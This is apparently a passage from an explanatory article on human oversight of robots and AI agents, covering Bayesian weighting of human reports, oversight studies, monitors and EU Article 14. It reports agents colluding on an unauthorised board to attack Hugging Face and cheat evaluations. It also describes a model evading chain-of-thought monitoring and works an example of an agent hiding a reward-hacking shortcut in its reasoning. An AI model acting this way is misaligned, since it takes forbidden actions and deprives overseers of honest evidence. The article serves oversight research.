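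Their robot also models its partner's beliefs from its own map. In one example, a player put a plate on a counter while the robot was looking elsewhere. The robot still believed that she was holding it, and that she believed this too.

Kolb and colleagues, whose newer system follows a person through a house, tried the next step, choosing what to tell her. In a simulation, someone returned home to find most objects moved, looked around and started an activity such as cooking. The software listed the objects whose location she probably had wrong, and a small language model picked those relevant to the activity. Its choices depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the request.

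| Method | Relevant objects it picked | Share of its picks that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| All objects in one request | 86% | 56% |
| One request for each object, with reasoning | 41% | 77% |

For every 100 relevant objects, the first method would mention 86, along with about 68 irrelevant ones. The second would mention 41, with about 12 irrelevant ones. The researchers prefer the second because they expect people to find wrong suggestions more annoying than missing ones. That makes sense for someone looking for a frying pan, but a firefighter would probably accept the longer list. The test used only a simulated person, who perceived everything in view perfectly.

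Filtering the display also makes errors harder to detect, because it removes beliefs the partner could have checked. Suppose the firefighter followed the robot past the storeroom while it scanned the room. The robot assumes she saw that the room was empty, so it leaves this belief off the tablet. She then hears the voice but never learns that the robot has marked the room as searched. A safer filter would shorten the list of alerts but keep the full map available, especially the beliefs that affect the robot's next plan.

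### What happens when the partner edits a probability?

Suppose the team knows that exactly one person is missing, and the robot assigns a probability of 8% to the storeroom, 52% to the stairwell and 40% to the office. The robot is heading to the stairwell when the firefighter hears a voice and taps "occupied" on the storeroom.

The simplest design replaces the robot's belief with hers, setting the storeroom to 100% and the other two places to 0%. A more careful design treats her tap as evidence and updates the odds with the same Bayes calculation used for the mine grid.

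Suppose she reports 80% of the people the robot has missed and raises a false alarm for 5% of empty rooms. Her report then multiplies the odds that someone is in the storeroom by 0.80/0.05, or 16, which raises the probability to 58%. Both robots turn round and go there.

This time the voice came from a radio. The robot scans the room with a camera that misses a person 20% of the time, and finds nobody.

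| | Before | Her report as evidence | Then an empty scan | Overwritten | Then an empty scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | 8% | 58% | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| Stairwell | 52% | 24% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Office | 40% | 18% | 34% | 0% | 0% |

The robot that treated her report as evidence has lost some time but goes back to the stairwell. The other robot can't recover from her mistaken tap on one room, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 100% or 0%. It will keep scanning the storeroom and never search the rest of the building, including the stairwell, where the missing person probably is.

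The careful design also has a drawback. If the voice was real and the camera missed the person, the robot leaves after one scan even though it still estimates a 22% chance that someone is inside. The firefighter would then have good reason to go in herself.

Mistakes can also spread through other people. Suppose the commander in the van sees the storeroom at 58%, takes this for the robot's own finding, and taps "occupied" as well. If the robot counts the commander's tap as a second independent report, it multiplies the odds by 16 again and reaches 96%. Even after an empty scan, one radio would leave the storeroom at 82%. The same thing happens if the tablet doesn't acknowledge the firefighter's first tap and she taps again.

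To prevent this, the software can store each report separately, with its author, time and basis, and calculate the probability from them. "Voice heard at the door, 10:04" would then count once, however many people repeat it. If the firefighter finds the radio, she can withdraw the report, and the software can remove its effect without losing what the robot has learned since. Showing the reports on the map would also let the commander see that the 58% is based mainly on a sound he has already heard about.

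### How much should a human report count?

This calculation treats the partner as a *noisy sensor*, an approach robotics researchers use to combine human reports with measurements. A report's weight depends on how much more often the person makes it when it is true than when it is false. Catching more errors therefore doesn't necessarily give a partner's objections more weight. The more suspicious partner described earlier catches 93% of errors but also disputes 16% of true beliefs, so her objection multiplies the odds by only 5.8. Her tap would raise the storeroom's probability to 34%, and the robot would continue to the stairwell, which would still be at 38%.

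Reliable detection and false-alarm rates are hard to get. In the museum, people identified 79% of Pepper's faulty records, and their false-alarm rate was between 2% and 24%. An objection from them should therefore multiply the odds of an error by about 3 to 43. In the storeroom example, the probability of an error would then be between 22% and 79%. Rates measured in a shelf task may also not apply to a task involving voices behind doors. A robot that has worked with someone for ten minutes will have even less data for estimating that person's rates.

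The firefighter's silence can also be evidence. If she would report 80% of the people the robot has missed, and she walks past the grey room without objecting, the probability that someone is inside should fall from 8% to about 2%. This holds only if she has seen the grey mark and was close enough to hear someone. If she hasn't looked at the tablet, the robot would become more confident for no reason. It needs evidence of what she has seen before it can interpret her silence.

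*Communicating Trust-based Beliefs and Decisions in Human-AI Teams using Visual Summaries* (Marossi, 2024) describes a cruder rule that RescueBot used. When a person reports that she has searched a room, the agent either marks the room as searched or ignores the report. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the report if the number is at or above its confidence in its judgement of her. Otherwise, it accepts the report only if her competence and willingness scores are both high enough. With a confidence of 0.35 and a low competence score, it would ignore 35% of her reports at random and fully accept the rest.

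Under this rule, the robot gives people the benefit of the doubt early on, which is sensible when it hardly knows them. But the rule doesn't account for how plausible a report is, so the robot treats a distrusted partner's claim about a room it has just scanned the same as her claim about a room it has never seen. Weighting the evidence avoids this, because the result also depends on what the robot already has reason to believe.

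Either method can go wrong if the agent judges its partner by its own map. Suppose the voice in the storeroom is real, but the robot's camera misses the person again on the second scan. The robot records a false alarm and gives the firefighter's next report less weight. A robot with a poor camera would do this most often to the partner who catches the most errors, and would gradually come to ignore her reports. The robot should update its record of her accuracy only from outcomes that don't depend on its sensors, such as what a colleague finds in the room.

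## Can people oversee autonomous agents by looking at their displayed beliefs?

The firefighter walks beside one robot and can look into a room it has marked. People who supervise software agents usually can't check an agent's beliefs so directly, and the agents may work for hours while the supervisor does something else. Suppose a company has an agent tidy its file server overnight. The agent wrongly concludes that one folder contains only copies of files kept elsewhere and writes this in its log. It deletes the folder at 2:10 a.m., almost seven hours before an administrator reads the log.

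The log displayed the false belief too late to help. An earlier message would have helped only if the log faithfully reported why the agent picked the folder, the administrator had time to read what may be thousands of lines, and she could stop the agent. If the agent actually picked the folder for its age and the log gave another reason, she would check the wrong fact.

Some invented figures show how these conditions combine. Suppose the log is faithful for 90% of the agent's errors and reaches her in time for 80% of those. She reads half of what reaches her, and can stop the agent nine times in ten. She then has a chance to prevent

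0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.32

of the errors, or about a third. She also has to recognise them, and if she manages that 60% of the time, she prevents about 19%. A perfectly faithful log would raise this only to 22%, whereas reading everything would double it.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists five oversight mechanisms: previewing the plan, confirming risky steps, pausing or taking over, explaining actions, and preferring reversible actions. With a reversible action, such as moving the folder to a recycle bin instead of deleting it, the administrator can still restore the files at nine.

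Supervisors can also begin oversight before there is a log to read. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. A plan shows an agent's beliefs only indirectly, but supervisors see it before the agent does any harm, so it is a good place to look for mistakes.

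### Do people correct bad plans?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online and an agent that ran on GPT-3.5. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and 63 could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

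The table shows the results for the 63 people who could not change anything. Experts had judged the first three plans to be flawed and the other three to be sound.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm setting | Sound | 94% | 95% |
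| Flight booking | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly varied, although success ranged from 0% to 98%. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, people distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones. Their distrust therefore didn't distinguish flawed plans from sound ones (*d′* = 0).

The experts' verdicts are a questionable standard, so that result is not as bad as it looks. The flawed credit card plan usually worked, so people who trusted it were mostly right. The plan for Japan was sound, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have seen in the plan. The currency task is the clearest failure of oversight. Its plan put both trades into a single step, and a tutorial had told participants that the agent could carry out only one action per step.

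Editing that plan raised the success rate from 0% to between 10% and 13%. But people also edited plans that needed no changes, and on the alarm task the success rate fell from about 92% to 78% when they could edit. Approving each action raised the success rate on the trip to Japan from 6% to 23%, because the bad itinerary appeared only at that stage. Averaged over all six tasks, neither editing plans nor approving actions significantly changed the success rate.

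He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people. All the plans were clearly structured and covered most of what the user asked for. One participant wrote that they looked nice and left no room for improvement. This explanation is likely, but the experiment had no untidy plans for comparison, so it can't show how much the neat format contributed.

### Newer agents and better displays

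GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so its mistakes may be a poor guide to theirs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows a record of its steps, reasons and screenshots.

In the first study, people supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

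The second study compared shorter displays. People found 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked each claim to a screenshot, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so these figures allow only a rough comparison. Several people wrote that they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable, which a flowchart is good at showing.

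In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and used answers from an agent running on GPT-5. Each person judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they rightly accepted an answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
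| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display made people faster, but the published averages imply that they found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

The new display also made people's confidence less informative. With the ordinary record, people felt less sure when they had missed an error, so a doubtful supervisor could have asked for a second opinion. With the new display, they felt as sure when they were wrong as when they were right. Twelve people are too few to measure this difference precisely, but a plausible cause is that the display made the agent's false beliefs more convincing. The researchers prepared the checklist from the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met got a green tick.

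*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) argues that making an agent's actions visible does not ensure effective oversight, and that displays should show how the work relates to the user's "mandate", her expectations of how the agent should do the task. On the file server, the mandate might be to delete only files that have a second copy. The aquarium study suggests that a tick beside this rule would not be enough. If the display instead gave the location of each second copy, the administrator could open the copies and check them herself.

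### Errors behind a passed test

A passed test, like a green tick, can make an agent's work look correct. In an October 2026 experiment, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

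Participants fixed these silent defects in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Knowledge of the subject seems to have mattered more than familiarity with the tool, as it did for the museum visitors who had filled the shelf themselves.

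People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time probably went on the repair. Their rate of keystrokes did not distinguish the two kinds of task, but they spent 62% of the time without typing in successful tasks, compared with 43% in the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged its supervisors by their clicks and keystrokes would therefore learn little about how well they were checking.

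A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task in which the tests had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it is a problem for anyone supervising an agent that is usually right, because long runs of good work encourage complacency.

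Supervision sometimes works. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs, such as hidden terms, when they supervised an agent. They often did this by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which is safe but leaves the work undone. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions that went by too quickly.

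Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had a similar difficulty. An agent's displayed reasoning helped them only when they could keep up with it and understand it.

### How long would it take to read everything?

People can't keep up when there are many agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

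If a supervisor needed ten seconds for each one, reading them all would take

70,000 × 10 seconds = 700,000 seconds ≈ 194 hours

or about 24 working days of eight hours. Ten seconds is an assumption, and a generous one for files. The average agent accounts for only about 58 messages, which take less than ten minutes to read, so the number of agents causes most of the problem.

The investigators faced the same limit afterwards. Three of them worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, which comes to 144 hours between them if each worked eight hours a day. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that they also reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. They presumably had to search, sample or use software.

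Sampling works well for common problems. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack, so reading the transcripts of ten randomly chosen agents would almost certainly have turned up at least one participant. If only 12 had taken part, the chance of finding one would have been about 10%. Sampling also can't reveal an attack until there is some trace of it to read, which may be too late.

### Who checks the summary?

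Having software read the messages and report what matters leaves people less to read, but it doesn't remove the need for trust. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that reduced supervision moves the work of checking elsewhere, and describes two resulting risks. A summary can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred. For example, "removed 14 duplicate folders" would hide the fact that one of them wasn't a duplicate. The system that acted may also write the explanation and the confidence statement that justify its action.

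A *monitor* is a separate program that reads an agent's actions and reasoning and flags anything suspicious. It avoids the second risk if it doesn't share the agent's blind spots. Suppose 70 of the 70,000 messages are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 70 harmful messages | 63 | 7 |
| 69,930 harmless messages | 699 | 69,231 |

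The supervisor now has 762 flagged messages to investigate. At two minutes each, this takes about 25 hours. Only one flag in twelve is correct, and she will never see the seven messages that the monitor missed.

Adding approval requests doesn't solve this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that constant requests lead to fatigue and superficial consent, and recommends focusing human attention on actions that are hard to reverse, highly uncertain or likely to affect other people. That seems right, but the software still has to recognise those actions. An agent that is sure a folder contains only copies will not treat deleting it as a serious step. A fixed rule requiring approval for every permanent deletion would catch this case, because it doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs.

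Supervisors can test a monitor by planting harmful messages and counting how many it flags, but this measures its hit rate only for the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a similar benchmark, which tests whether monitors can identify important choices that an agent made without telling the user and locate the evidence. With that evidence, people can check a flag themselves. If a monitor reports only "risk: high", an administrator has to trust it, but if it reports "Folder deleted; no second copy found at this address", she can check that address.

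### Rewarding an agent for a reassuring display

Even a good monitor depends on what the agent writes, and training can change what it writes. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Suppose a grader gives the file-server agent one point for a tidy server. Comparing files carefully succeeds within the time limit 60% of the time, while deleting all the old files satisfies the grader 90% of the time. To discourage this shortcut, an engineer has the grader read the agent's reasoning and subtract a point whenever it mentions deleting files by age.

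| What the agent does | What its reasoning mentions | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares files | Comparing files | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Deletes by age | Deleting by age | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Deletes by age | Comparing files | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Before the change, honest and misleading reasoning about the shortcut earned the same score, so training gave the agent no reason to hide it. Afterwards, the agent scores highest by taking the shortcut and writing something else. The engineer would see the suspicious passages disappear and might think she had solved the problem, when training had only removed her evidence of it. Penalising the missing files would work better, because it lowers the score for the shortcut whatever the agent writes.

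Training won't always end this way. If giving up the shortcut is easier for the agent than misdescribing it, the penalty may work as she intended. But she can no longer tell from the reasoning which has happened. The algorithm that adjusted a car's display to raise passengers' trust had a similar weakness. A company would face the same problem if it chose between models by how reassuring their reasoning sounds.

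In an announcement reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, OpenAI says it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that monitors can still find it. It also discloses that graders accidentally scored the chain of thought (CoT) in some training of released models. OpenAI fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that the scoring had made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

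### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's own findings have become less reassuring over time. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines *monitorability* as how well a monitor can predict important properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceptive. At the time, reinforcement learning at the scale in use did not seem to reduce monitorability much. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this poor control as good news for safety.

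OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such tests, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

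In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour, which is some evidence for the improvement. Flags count only what a monitor detects, so fewer flags can mean better behaviour, weaker detection or both. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and flags 100 cases, but catches only 60% of Astra's and flags 50. The actual number of cases would then be about 111 for Sol and 83 for Astra, a fall of a quarter rather than a half. These detection rates are invented, and a monitor that also sees an agent's actions may catch almost as much when the agent's reasoning becomes less revealing. But comparing the two models' behaviour still requires an estimate of how detection changed.

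Graders may not have caused Astra's lower monitorability. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes another feature that worries safety researchers, the reported use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and can therefore do more computation without producing any text. Several experts were less concerned about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

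OpenAI concludes it needs ways to audit a model's alignment beyond examining its chain of thought. It has also added automated monitoring wherever customers use Astra with tools. Both steps make sense, but customers will have to rely on monitors whose error rates they can't measure themselves.

### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

European law will require human oversight for some of these systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

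- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

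These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the law took effect. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

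The article explicitly covers the ability to stop a system, and its requirement to understand and monitor the system implies a faithful, timely display. But it does not limit how much one person has to read or specify what share of errors overseers must catch. A provider could offer a stop button, a clear display and a warning about automation bias, and still leave one person with 70,000 messages to read.

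The warning alone may not help much. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that the tests were incomplete, but the participants still failed to fix 61% of the silent defects. A rehearsal with planted errors would show an overseer how many she misses, which is more specific than a general warning that people rely on machines too much. After participants in the experiment saw their first-round results, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the gain.

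For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 generally also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person independently missed 61% of errors, only 37% of errors would get past both. But two people who look at the same persuasive display will tend to miss the same errors, so the second check helps most when the second person starts from different evidence.
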